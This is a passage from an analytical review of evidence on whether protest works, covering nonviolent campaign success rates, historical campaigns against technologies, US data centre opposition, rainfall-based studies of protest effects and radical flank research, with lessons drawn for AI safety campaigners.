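Governments may also have become better at defeating protesters. Waging Nonviolence lists three methods that Chenoweth calls "politically savvy": keeping elites loyal, infiltrating and dividing the opposition, and strengthening the government's claim to legitimacy. Brutality explains less of the fall. Peace Science Digest, also summarizing Chenoweth's research, reports that mass killings of nonviolent movements had become rarer, although 92 percent of campaigns since 2007 had met some lethal violence, compared with 80 percent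 between 1900 and 2006. That 12-point rise alone could lower the success rate by at most 12 points, and only if every campaign that met lethal violence failed and every other campaign succeeded.

Dahl and colleagues also found that physical repression had decreased. In non-democracies with mass campaigns, it averaged 0.63 in the 1980s and 0.45 in the 2010s, on a scale from 0 to 1. Formal restrictions on civil society groups were looser in the 2010s than in the 1980s. The subtler methods could still matter a great deal, but nobody has good data across a hundred countries on bribes to generals or on informers in opposition parties.

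Security forces defected in 25 percent of the campaign-years in Holmberg's data before 2000 and in 13.5 percent afterwards, which may help explain the fall in success rates. Governments may have learned to keep their officers loyal. Or officers may abandon a government only when they think it will fall, in which case defections fell because more campaigns were failing.

Chenoweth gives foreign influence less weight than Dahl and colleagues do. In 2020 Chenoweth considered whether America's retreat from promoting democracy had hurt protesters, and concluded that mass participation and defections had historically mattered much more than foreign governments. Dahl and colleagues find the international explanation more plausible, because a good theory has to account for the rise in success as well as the fall. Social media can't explain why mass protest seldom led to democracy before the 1980s,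 but the end of the Cold War might explain the change. The United States pressed President Marcos to hold elections, Gorbachev's reforms weakened communist parties elsewhere, and some lenders made aid to African governments depend on political reform. Later, China offered autocrats support without such conditions. Dahl and colleagues call these examples suggestive and did not test the theory.

### Could better records produce the fall?

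Dataset compilers now find failures they would once have missed, because a crushed protest in a provincial town leaves videos and online news reports. Chenoweth suggests that easier access to information may be one reason the number of recorded campaigns has grown. Ninety-six nonviolent campaigns began in the 2010s, compared with 60 in the decade before. If compilers have always found the successful campaigns, most of the additional ones they now find will be failures, and the measured success rate will drop.

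In this invented example, 34 of 100 nonviolent campaigns succeed in each decade, so nothing has changed except the records.

| | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 34 | 34 |
| Failures | 66 | 66 |
| Successes in the dataset | 34 | 34 |
| Failures in the dataset | 18 | 66 |
| Measured success rate | 65% | 34% |

Better recording of failures could explain the whole published fall only if the compilers missed 73 percent of failures in the 1990s and none in the 2010s. If they instead missed a third of the failures in the 1990s, the true success rate for that decade was about 55 percent, which still leaves a fall of more than 20 percentage points.

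Two facts suggest that better recording of failed campaigns is not the main cause of the fall. The success rate of armed campaigns also fell, even though compilers had fairly systematic sources on them throughout. The average size of recorded campaigns grew after 2010 in the data Dahl and colleagues used, whereas it should have shrunk if compilers were mostly adding small failed campaigns. Dahl and colleagues do think better detection may partly explain why NAVCO's median campaign has become slightly smaller.

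Unfinished campaigns also make success rates harder to compare. The overall rates in Chenoweth's 2020 article cover only the 565 of 628 campaigns that had ended by 2019, while the 2011 book counted unfinished campaigns as failures. Suppose 60 of the 96 nonviolent campaigns that began in the 2010s had ended and 20 had won, a success rate of 33 percent. If half of the other 36 went on to win, the final rate would be 40 percent. If only four did, it would be 25 percent. The lower figure seems more likely, given Williamson's estimate that a campaign's chance of winning falls with each year it continues.

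### Easy targets and weak challengers

The governments that movements face have changed too, which can lower the success rate even if neither protesters nor governments learn anything. Suppose half of 100 autocracies are fragile and half are durable, and a campaign has an 80 percent chance of success against a fragile one and a 20 percent chance against a durable one. If all 100 face campaigns in the first decade, 50 fall. Only 10 of the 50 survivors are fragile, so if all the survivors face campaigns in the next decade, 16 fall and the success rate drops from 50 to 32 percent.

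Chenoweth is sceptical of explanations like this because observers tend to call a government unshakeable until it falls and weak afterwards, as with Omar al-Bashir's in Sudan. This is a good reason not to judge individual governments with hindsight, but it doesn't rule out a change in the average.

Dahl and colleagues tested whether campaigns had moved to less promising places. The decline remained when they left out the Middle East and North Africa, and non-democracies with campaigns in the 2010s were richer than those in earlier decades. But region and income are poor measures of fragility. The idea that the easy targets have already fallen also can't explain why success rates rose in the first place, unless something made many governments fragile at once. The loss of Soviet support around 1989 could have done that in Eastern Europe, and the most fragile governments would then have fallen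 within a few years.

The challengers may have changed in a similar way. If social media makes campaigns easier to start, the data now include causes that would once have been too weak to draw a large crowd. Suppose 60 campaigns would have begun anyway and half of them win, while 36 more begin only because organising has become easier and a tenth of those win. The overall success rate is 35 percent, even though none of the original 60 had a worse chance than before.

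### The formal test

Most reports of the decline compare percentages. Dahl and colleagues instead modelled the chance that a non-democracy would become a democracy in each year from 1900 to 2019. They compared countries with and without a pro-democracy campaign of at least 1,000 people, counting a country as having a campaign while it was active and for two years after it ended. They adjusted for income, population and how long the country had been undemocratic, and let the effect of mobilisation vary over time.

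The estimated effect of mobilisation was close to zero for most of the 20th century. It became clearly positive in the early 1980s, peaked just before 2000 and lost statistical significance around 2014. Letting this effect vary over time improved the model far more than doing the same for any other factor. To see whether a few cases were responsible for the pattern, the researchers switched outcomes at random. The peak flattened noticeably only after they changed more than 20 successes to failures, and the recent decline became much weaker only after they changed about 10 post-2010 failures to successes.

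In NAVCO, a campaign can succeed by removing a hated ruler without making the country a democracy, as Iran's revolution did in 1979. But Dahl and colleagues found that the effect of mobilisation on whether leaders lost power also faded around 2010, after lasting for most of the century. That makes a real decline likely, though an effect too small to detect may remain. The cause of the decline is still unsettled. The *About* page on Chenoweth's website describes a book in progress on the "puzzling decline" of civil resistance.

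### Forecasting a campaign in 2027

Of ten nonviolent campaigns against governments in 2027, a forecaster would expect about five to win based on the 1900–2006 average, three based on the rate for the 2010s, and one or two based on the press figure for the early 2020s. The recent rates are more relevant but less precise, because they come from fewer campaigns. If the 2010s rate comes from about 60 finished campaigns, its 95 percent interval runs from roughly 22 to 46 percent.

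Assuming the decline will continue is no safer than using the old average. A rate that halves every decade gives no indication of when it will stop falling, and Dahl and colleagues found that the high success of the 1990s followed decades of failure. Chenoweth's 2020 article ended hopefully, calling the pandemic a "much-needed reset" that many movements had used wisely. Two years later, in a passage that Chief Organizer quotes, Chenoweth wrote that 2020 and 2021 had "been the worst years on record for people power".

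For AI campaigners, the kind of government matters more than the year. Dahl and colleagues studied only non-democracies, and several of the proposed causes, such as more loyal officers or support from China, have little to do with passing a law in a democracy. Weak organisation, another proposed cause, has some of the least consistent evidence behind it, but it could hurt an AI campaign as much as it could hurt a revolution, since a bill may need supporters who keep calling their legislators for two years after a rally.

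Chenoweth and Kang's dataset could help, because it includes reform campaigns and anyone can download it. A researcher could use it to calculate success rates by decade for reform campaigns in democracies alone, again adjusting for better recording. But the data stop in 2018, before the first large protests about AI.

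## Collections of campaigns against technologies

Almost none of the campaigns behind these success rates tried to stop a technology, so some AI safety advocates have looked for campaigns that did. In his book *The Coming Wave*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman argued that important technologies nearly always spread and that slowing AI down isn't an option. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, replied with a set of cases in which protest may have held a technology back. Harrison disclosed having taken part in several AI protests.

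### Six technologies and eleven estimates

Harrison looked for technologies that resembled AI in who was developing them, how much money and strategic advantage were at stake, and why people wanted to restrain them. Harrison also included only cases in which protest (including open letters and other public advocacy) "might have been influential". Six technologies qualified: geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, CFCs (chemicals that damage the ozone layer) and genetically modified (GM) crops.

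Harrison then estimated how many percentage points protest had added to the probability of each outcome. The last column of this table lists one other factor that might explain each outcome.

| Outcome | Points added by protest | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard's SCoPEx geoengineering test halted | 30–60 | None obvious |
| Britain's SPICE geoengineering test cancelled | 10–30 | A conflict of interest over a patent |
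| Kazakhstan gives up nuclear weapons | 5–15 | American money and diplomacy |
| Sweden drops its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 | High cost and little military value |
| Reagan moves towards arms control | 20–40 | He had offered missile cuts before the biggest US march |
| Later nuclear treaties | 5–15 | A new Soviet leader |
| Britain adopts stronger climate policies | 40–70 | Advice from official experts |
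| Germany phases out nuclear power | 10–30 | The Fukushima accident |
| First national bans on CFCs | 5–25 | New scientific findings |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs | 1–10 | Profitable substitutes |
| Europe stops approving GM crops | 30–50 | Food scares |

These ranges are Harrison's judgements after two to five hours of research on each case. Harrison first defined influence as 100 percent minus the chance that the outcome would have happened without protest, but a reader pointed out that this assumes protest made the outcome certain. If the chance was 40 percent without protest and 70 percent with it, protest added 30 percentage points, not the 60 that the original formula gives.

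The two geoengineering cases show why the order of events matters. Both projects were early steps towards spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. Harvard planned a test flight in northern Sweden that would not have released any particles. An advisory committee put it on hold about a month after Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, an Indigenous organisation, demanded its cancellation. The British scientists behind SPICE postponed their test in September 2011, and campaigners published their open letter later the same day, so the letter can't have caused the postponement, though the scientists may have expected opposition. Harrison adds that both were university projects, and universities are probably more sensitive to public pressure than companies with billions invested in AI.

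In Kazakhstan, a movement that began in 1989 forced the authorities to cancel 11 of that year's 18 scheduled nuclear tests, and the test site closed two years later. This is good evidence that protest affected testing. The evidence that the movement influenced the country's decision to give up the weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union is weaker, because the United States was offering money and technical help to remove them. In Sweden, public opinion turned against a Swedish bomb in the 1960s, and building one could have split the ruling Social Democrats. But the party's leaders also wanted to spend the money on welfare.

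The highest estimate is for Extinction Rebellion's effect on British climate policy. Harrison thinks the government's pledge to reach net zero emissions by 2050 probably came one to three years sooner because of the group. But ministers had asked their official climate advisers about a net zero target in October 2018, a month before the group first blocked London's bridges. A researcher could easily miss that date when spending only a few hours on a case.

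Sometimes protest works through a political party, which takes much longer. Germany's Green party grew out of the anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s, entered government in 1998 and helped pass a slow phase-out of nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the plants' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when it faced mass protests and was losing votes to the Greens. Fukushima explains the timing, but the accident might have had less effect in a country without a strong anti-nuclear party.

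The CFC case is the least encouraging for AI campaigners. Environmental groups publicised the danger and organised boycotts, but by the late 1980s the chemical company DuPont could expect to profit from selling substitutes. Harrison sees no obvious substitute for the most advanced AI models, so their developers have much less reason to accept a phase-out.

### Europe's turn against GM crops

Harrison also studied the European protests against GM crops in depth, reading for 70 to 80 hours and surveying six historians. Campaigners had questioned the safety of genetic engineering since the 1980s, when most Europeans had barely heard of it. Then in March 1996 the British government announced a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal human illness, just as GM crops were arriving in Europe. In February 1997 scientists revealed that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly.

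Neither event involved GM crops, but press coverage of GM food grew and became more hostile. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. In 1997 several countries banned GM crops that the EU had approved. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and other large chains had followed by the spring of 1999. That June, five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, and the EU approved none for several years.

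Mad cow disease could have made people distrust official assurances about food even without any protests. But somebody had to connect a cattle disease with genetically modified maize, and groups that had been organising for a decade were ready to do so. If protest worked only because of the food scare, an AI group can prepare for a similar event but can't cause one.

The supermarkets can't have started the change in policy, because the first national bans came before Iceland's decision. They may have sped it up by convincing politicians that shoppers didn't want GM food. Friends of the Earth had pressed the chains with leaflets and media campaigns, so the supermarkets' decisions were partly a result of protest. Treating those decisions as a rival explanation would understate the effect of protest, just as holding turnout constant can understate the effect of nonviolence.

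Another possibility is that few Europeans had much to lose from a ban. The first GM crops mainly helped farmers control weeds and insects, and shoppers saw little benefit. Harrison argues that activists overcame a powerful industry, but the $140 million or more that Harrison says biotechnology companies spent on lobbying between 1998 and 2003 was spent in the United States, where the companies won. The figure for Europe is $5 million, which the seed company Monsanto spent on a single advertising campaign.

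Trade may have mattered too, since a ban on GM crops kept out products that were mostly American. The study found no alliance between environmentalists and businesses seeking protection from imports, but a government can protect its farmers without one. A reader pointed out to Harrison that Europe also continued to import GM products, including large amounts of animal feed that its livestock farmers needed. European governments therefore restricted the growing of GM crops much more than their use.

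The structure of the EU also helped the protesters. Each national government could set its own rules, and a few governments together could block approvals for everyone. Green parties had also joined the governments of France and Germany. These factors and the protests were too closely connected for anyone to say how much each contributed. Harrison's range of 30 to 50 points is plausible, but the evidence doesn't rule out 10 points.

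Activists also destroyed GM crops, and the number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The destruction may not have caused this drop, because companies had little reason to keep testing crops they could no longer sell.

### Lessons for AI protesters

The most encouraging lesson for a group like PauseAI is that a movement may not need huge crowds. The study found no GM protest in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people, and small stunts attracted a lot of press coverage. It also suggests that events other than disasters can set off a movement. Harrison advises groups to build their organisations before such an event, so that they can grow quickly when it comes.

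Harrison also recommends talking less about the probability of extinction and more about injustice, such as a few chief executives making decisions for everyone. Opponents of GM crops cast Monsanto as a villain, with slogans such as "Monsatan", but their success is weak evidence for this advice because plenty of losing campaigns have named villains too. Harrison advises against sabotaging the supply of computer chips, because it would alienate potential supporters and invite a crackdown. Harrison is more open to disrupting high-profile AI events, but warns that this could put off sympathetic researchers inside AI companies.

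Despite these reasons for hope, the study concluded that protesters would struggle to win a pause in the short run, because no party in power supported one. It also judged in 2023 that AI companies were probably spending no more on lobbying than biotechnology companies had. That comparison is now out of date because the AI industry has begun to spend so much on politics.

The scientific consensus is that GM foods on the market are safe, so the campaign may have won by spreading a mistaken fear. Its success therefore doesn't show that governments respond to protesters because the protesters are right.

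### Choosing cases by their outcome

Harrison's list leaves out failed campaigns by design, because it includes a case only if protest might have helped to restrain a technology. NAVCO is also missing some failed campaigns, but unintentionally.

| | Governments restrain it | Governments don't |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 10 | 90 |
| No protest | 10 | 90 |

Protest makes no difference in this table. If the bottom row were 2 and 98 instead, governments would restrain technologies five times as often when people protested. A researcher who collects only technologies that governments restrained amid protest would find the same ten cases in both versions, and could write a convincing history of each.

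This doesn't defeat Harrison's main argument. Suleyman had suggested that saying no to a technology isn't possible, and one good counterexample is enough to refute that. But the six counterexamples aren't evidence about a new campaign's chances. They also can't support general lessons, such as that broad coalitions win, because the list includes no losing coalitions for comparison.

A list like this can also miss successes. One of Harrison's readers pointed out that when protesters stop a technology early, people may later assume it was never going to work. Harrison agreed, and had already set aside one possible example, the Boeing 2707 supersonic airliner. Over 30 groups lobbied against it, and the US Senate cut its funding in 1971, but it also had severe technical problems and rising costs.

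Researchers making a fair list would choose the technologies first and look up the outcomes afterwards. They might take every technology that drew organised opposition in a dozen countries after 1950, decide in advance how much opposition qualifies, and record what happened after five years and after twenty. They would also need similar technologies that nobody protested against, including some that governments abandoned anyway. An American plan to use nuclear explosions for civilian purposes collapsed mainly because it was expensive and commercially useless.

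The list would include many protests that changed little. Large demonstrations in France in the 1970s stopped very few of the country's planned nuclear reactors. Activists opposed GM crops in both the United States and Europe, but American farmers now grow more than 70 million hectares of them a year, compared with about 0.1 million in the EU. By comparing France with Germany, or the United States with Europe, researchers can hold the technology constant and look for other differences, such as whether the protesters had allies in government.

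In a footnote, Harrison mentions an existing collection that is closer to AI. It covers 61 automated systems, for tasks such as detecting fraud and recognising faces, that Western governments cancelled between 2011 and 2020. Harrison left these out because governments had mostly wanted them for efficiency, a weaker motive than the profits and rivalry behind advanced AI. The collection also includes only cancelled systems, so a researcher would have to add the systems that governments kept despite protests.

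### Counting blocked data centres

Disputes over data centres could eventually provide a fairer test, because there are hundreds of these disputes and some end with the developer building the data centre. Three organisations publish the main US counts. The first is Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The second is Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, whose figures appear in Johnson (2026), *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*. The third is Heatmap Pro, a market intelligence service whose results appear in Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

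| Compiler | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | July–September | Cancelled | Not stated | About $130 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | January–September | Cancelled | Not stated | At least $260 billion |

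Heatmap Pro's value for the third quarter is about twice Relae's, although both count only projects that developers or officials stopped. Heatmap News thinks even its own figure is probably too low, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. Data Center Watch's totals also vary a lot from quarter to quarter, because one or two enormous projects can change them. Its *Q2 2025 Update* counted $98 billion for that quarter.

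Its count of opposition groups also grew unevenly. Fortune (2026) reports that the number rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, then to 843 after another three months. Opposition may have surged and then levelled off, but the compilers may also have searched more widely in early 2026.

### What counts as blocked

Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, draws on local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. It counts a project as blocked if officials reject it or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition. It counts a project as delayed if something has disrupted its original timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. The disruption can be a lawsuit, a longer review or local opposition that makes the developer change its plans.

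This method doesn't estimate what would have happened without the opposition. Data Center Watch itself warns that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", since power supplies, regulations and market conditions matter too. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the data centres due to open that year would be late, according to *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026). Sightline listed power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and community opposition among the causes. A project delayed by a lack of electricity could easily be counted as delayed by opposition if local residents also objected to it.

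Official decisions are easier to attribute than withdrawals, because a developer may blame local opposition when it ran short of money, or the market when it lost a political fight. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that, of Relae's 16 stopped projects, local governments formally denied seven and ended four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

Data Center Watch's total for blocked projects can include projects that moved to another site. The largest blocked project in its first report was a $14 billion plan in Arizona, which the developer Tract withdrew in May 2024. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project nearby, with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a nearby site as a separate project, so the first one still counted as blocked. Without it, the blocked total would fall from $18 billion to about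 $4 billion.

The delayed list includes projects that were going ahead. County officials in Virginia approved a $3 billion campus by three votes to two in October 2024, but it was still on the list the following March because it needed a substation and power lines that opponents might fight. The report doesn't list projects that met opposition and opened on time, so nobody can use it to calculate how often opponents succeed. Data Center Watch has published more since, but its summary for *Q1 2026* combines blocked and delayed projects, and outsiders have to buy the details of individual projects.

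Heatmap News gives something like a success rate, reporting that about half the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled. We can't tell from this how many of them would otherwise have gone ahead, because opponents may gather where a proposal is already weak, and developers also cancel projects that nobody opposes. It would be more useful to compare contested projects with uncontested ones of the same size and with the same access to electricity.

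### From the protest to the decision

Unlike a count, a detailed case study can show how opposition stopped a project. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled the project the next month. Each step is on the public record, and the cancellation would be hard to explain without the vote.

In Prince William County, Virginia, residents and a battlefield preservation trust instead sued over the county's rezoning of land for the Digital Gateway. This $24.7 billion project made up more than half the value of the delayed projects in Data Center Watch's first report. A judge dismissed one of the lawsuits in 2024, but another ruling later invalidated the rezoning. An appeals court upheld that ruling in March 2026, and both developers gave up, according to the University of Florida.

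A dataset would record both projects as "blocked". An organiser who reads the cases learns that one group needed enough voters to win a recall, while the other needed lawyers and a decision that a court could overturn. Researchers can also look for evidence that the protests didn't block the project, such as a developer's letter cancelling its order for electrical equipment before the first public meeting. A single case can show which step a campaign would have to copy, but not how often the method works.

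### Local victories and frontier AI

Most AI safety campaigns would have trouble copying the crucial step. A data centre needs permission from officials whose voters live beside it and put up with the noise while most of the benefits go elsewhere, but no town council votes on whether a company may train a more powerful model. If one council rejects a data centre, the company can also try another county or country.

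Heatmap Pro's $260 billion in cancellations is a large sum, but it equals only about 9 percent of the industry's planned investment. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* puts that investment at about $3 trillion, for US projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. If the country's computing capacity doubled every year and opponents permanently removed 9 percent of it, capacity would reach any given level about seven weeks later than otherwise. The effect on the most advanced models could be even smaller, because a company short of computers might cut back on other uses first.

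Meanwhile, the number of planned US projects tripled between March and August 2026, according to figures from the data firm Cleanview published by Construction Dive. Better tracking may explain some of that rise, but the figures give no sign that opposition has stopped the boom.

Wider restrictions could matter more because they make it harder for developers to move projects elsewhere. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes local governments adopting moratoriums before any developer has applied, including one in an Arkansas county that lasts through 2031. The governor of Texas has ordered an audit and a statewide pause on grid connections. If enough states did the same for long enough, a shortage of sites could slow AI development, even if no state intended that.

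But most opponents of data centres are not trying to slow AI. *The data center fight is going global* (Rogers, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, most often for environmental reasons such as water, energy and noise. Rogers and colleagues at Social Change Lab also tested 11 arguments about AI's harms in a randomised trial of 3,467 people. Environmental damage was most strongly linked to willingness to act, and the risk of human extinction least strongly.

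AI safety groups could find many allies in these disputes, but the alliance may end when the neighbours get what they want. A company could meet their demands by building further from homes, using less water and paying for its own power supply, and still train the same model.

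## Studies that isolate the effect of protest in democracies

A cause's popularity can produce both large crowds and victories, so several researchers have used rain as an instrumental variable to isolate the effect of the crowds. Rain keeps some people at home however much their town supports the cause, so during a nationwide protest, the places where it rained can serve as a comparison group for the places that stayed dry.

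Wet places like Seattle may also vote differently from dry places like Phoenix for reasons unrelated to protest, so these studies adjust for how likely each place was to have rain on that date.

### What dry weather did for the Tea Party

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to the Tea Party, a conservative movement that opposed the Obama administration. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people, less than 0.3 percent of the population, attended the movement's first large coordinated rallies on April 15, 2009, the deadline for filing US tax returns.

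Rain roughly halved attendance, lowering the share of a county's population that attended by 0.082 percentage points. In the November 2010 House elections, the share of the population that voted Republican was 1.04 percentage points higher in dry counties than in rainy ones. Dividing 1.04 by 0.082 gives between 12 and 13 extra Republican votes for each extra protester, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 21.

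Few protesters could personally persuade 12 people to vote. Madestam and colleagues think the rallies started local groups that went on recruiting. By July 2010, dry counties had about 13 percent more local organisers than rainy ones, and roughly twice as many people attended the next year's rallies there. Shortly before the election, an average of 12 percent of people strongly supported the movement, and the share was about 6 percentage points higher in dry districts than in rainy ones. The number of Democratic votes hardly changed, so the movement probably gained more by bringing out Republican voters than by converting Democrats.

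The rallies also affected legislators who were already in office. The American Conservative Union scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 on about two dozen votes a year. In 2010, House members from dry districts scored 3 to 4 points higher, or about one more conservative vote each. This was a small change compared with the average gap between the parties of about 85 points, but few studies of protest find any effect on how legislators vote.

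### Other effects of rain

The method assumes that rain affects elections only by changing how many people protest. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, lists 194 ways that studies using the weather might violate this kind of assumption. Mellon reviewed 289 studies and concluded that plausible side effects of the weather are often large enough to overturn the published results.

Rain on one Wednesday probably affected an election 19 months later only through the rallies. But rain can harm a rally in ways other than lowering turnout. People may go home early, and photographers may get worse pictures. Where it rained, local newspapers published 20 to 25 percent less about the Tea Party that week, and Madestam and colleagues accept that rain may have affected coverage directly. If 0.3 of the 1.04 points came from something other than attendance, the estimate would fall from over 12 votes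 per protester to 9. The finding that dry rallies helped the movement more than wet ones is therefore more certain than any figure per protester.

Rainfall is also highly correlated across nearby US counties, as Cooperman (2017) warns in *Randomization Inference with Rainfall Data*. Suppose a storm crosses a region that was already turning against the Republicans. Hundreds of counties will show the same coincidence of rain and falling Republican support, and treating each one as separate evidence will make the result look far more certain than it is. In simulations for *Spurious Weather Effects*, standard tests detected nonexistent effects up to 99 percent of the time.

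Madestam and colleagues checked whether coincidence could explain the result by rerunning the analysis with rain from hundreds of other April days since 1980. None of those days produced as large an overall effect. Rain on the day of the rallies also did not predict the 2008 election results, which preceded the rallies, as expected if the rallies caused the later difference. These checks make coincidence unlikely.

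Comparing counties where it rained on the day of a protest with counties where it stayed dry can't detect effects that both share. For example, if television coverage of the Tea Party rallies made people across the country more sympathetic or more hostile to the movement, the comparison would miss that change.

### The riots of April 1968

The political scientist Omar Wasow also used rain to study the violent protests that followed Martin Luther King's assassination on April 4, 1968. Counties with more rain in the following week were less likely to have one of these 137 protests nearby. Wasow estimates that a nearby violent protest lowered the Democratic share of the presidential vote that November by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in counties that were at least 90 percent white. Rain just before the assassination, or after most of the unrest had ended, was not clearly related to the vote.

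The size of this effect is uncertain. When Wasow compared counties without using rain, the loss was only 1.6 to 1.8 points. Even a loss of about 2 points might have mattered, because the Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about 75 percent of Wasow's simulations of the election without the riots.

Wasow found the opposite pattern for nonviolent Black-led protests. In counties near them, the Democratic vote share was about 1.6 percentage points higher than in similar counties without one nearby. But this comparison doesn't use rainfall to isolate the effect of protest, and activists may have protested more where opinion was already moving their way, so the evidence that nonviolent protest helped is weaker than the evidence that violence hurt.

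News coverage may explain the contrast. Front pages mentioned civil rights more often during waves of nonviolent protest, and mentioned riots more often during waves of violent protest. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 percent in December 1962 to 48 percent in mid-1963. By August 1967, 41 percent named crime and disorder.

In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientist Ryan Enos urges caution about drawing lessons from this period, because racial tension was near its peak and the riots were far more destructive than recent unrest. Enos and colleagues also found that rioting in Los Angeles made voters more liberal on some education measures, so riots don't always produce a backlash. Neither study gives an AI group reason to think violence would help it. Both concern unrest over racial injustice, which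 is very different from a planned attack on an AI company.

### What reviewers make of the evidence

A critical review posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, relies only on natural experiments, in which something like the weather substitutes for random assignment. The reviewer is 90 percent confident that protests work in some contexts, but much less sure how far this generalises, because all the protests studied were large, nationwide and American. The reviewer also discloses having donated to PauseAI US and preferring to find that protests work.

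The review shows that the rainfall method can fail. A study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests found that rain affected the presidential vote, but rain in other fortnights seemed to affect it too. Six of nine such checks gave statistically significant results where there should have been none, so the reviewer left the study out of the main analysis. A study of the first Earth Day, in 1970, did much better on similar checks. Rain that day predicted lower support for environmental spending in surveys from 1977 to 1993, though the result was clear only for people who had been under 20 in 1970.

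The reviewer combined the Tea Party study with one of the 2017 Women's March and estimated that an extra 0.1 percent of the population protesting raises the vote share of the candidates the protesters favour by about 1.2 percentage points. To allow for unpublished research, the reviewer then added two hypothetical studies that found no effect. The estimate fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant. Two studies are too few to predict the effect of the next protest with much confidence.

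Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies movements, had reviewed much of the same research in 2022. It expressed strong confidence that protests can have significant short-term effects, and medium confidence that they can shift votes by 2 to 5 percent. The EA Forum review mostly accepts these conclusions, though it says "medium" might be a fairer label for confidence in the short-term effects. It mainly criticises the lab for overstating what individual studies prove. For example, the lab wrote that Wasow's comparison of similar counties mimicked an experiment, and it treated the Black Lives Matter result as evidence of causation.

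The lab had low confidence that protests influence policy. The EA Forum review does not revise that judgement, arguing that no natural experiment has tested whether protests affect policy. This overlooks the Tea Party study's evidence on votes in Congress.

Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* is more cautious, with low to moderate confidence in its overall assessment. It finds protest promising for attracting media coverage and mobilising existing supporters, but less so for improving public opinion. It also finds too little evidence to conclude that protests reliably win laws or corporate commitments, because campaigners nearly always combine protests with other tactics.

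Animal Charity Evaluators gives the example of the British group Animal Rising, which disrupted the Grand National horse race in 2023. People who knew about the protest had more negative attitudes towards animals immediately afterwards, but this link had disappeared six months later. The following year, the race's organisers changed several rules to protect the horses. Animal Charity Evaluators also describes a two-year study of climate protests in Britain, Sweden and Germany, which found gains of less than one percentage point in people's intention to vote for pro-climate parties.

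This table separates the effects on attitudes, votes and policy. Only the first three rows use rain.

| Protest | Attitudes | Votes | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Strong support up about 6 points | Republican share up about 1.6 points | About one more conservative vote per House member in 2010 |
| Riots of April 1968 | Not tested with rain | Democratic share down 5.6 to 7.9 points in mostly white counties | Not tested |
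| Earth Day, 1970 | More support for environmental spending among those then under 20 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Climate protests in three countries | No figure given | Intended vote for pro-climate parties up 0.2 to 0.8 points | No figure given |
| Grand National, 2023 | Worse at first, no link after six months | Not tested | Rule changes a year later, cause uncertain |

The Grand National row shows why one overall verdict on protest would be misleading. Annoying the public for a few months may be acceptable to a group that wants a company to change a rule, but not to one that needs to win a referendum the following week.

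### Radical groups and their moderate allies

Disruptive tactics can reduce support for a cause while helping the moderate groups that share it. Animal Charity Evaluators cites three American experiments, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, in which tactics such as blocking traffic raised awareness but lowered support for the cause. Activists had said they used these tactics because they expected them to build support.

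Simpson and co-authors (2022) looked instead at support for a moderate group. They had people read about a movement and varied whether it also contained a more radical group. When the radical group used extreme tactics, the moderate one seemed more reasonable by comparison and gained support. Extreme demands alone did not have this effect. Because the researchers decided who read which description, the results avoid the selection problem in NAVCO's comparison of campaigns with and without violent flanks. But participants only read about the movement and did not experience any disruption themselves.

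Social Change Lab's polling around Just Stop Oil's disruption of the M25 motorway in November 2022 suggests that radical tactics can increase support for more moderate organisations outside an experiment too. Friends of the Earth gained support, though there were also some signs of polarisation. Earlier, in spring 2022, Social Change Lab commissioned three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each, before, during and after protests by Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion. Support for climate policies did not fall. Surveys like these can't fully separate the effect of protests from that of other news, and people who notice a protest may differ from those who don't.

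Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a newer experiment on reactions to typical press coverage. Researchers gathered every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protest over two years, picked 100 at random, with widely read articles more likely to be chosen, and showed them to a broadly representative group of adults. The preliminary results are mixed but mostly favourable to the environmental cause. Testing real articles is more informative than testing a description written by the researchers, which might be more or less favourable than what people actually read.

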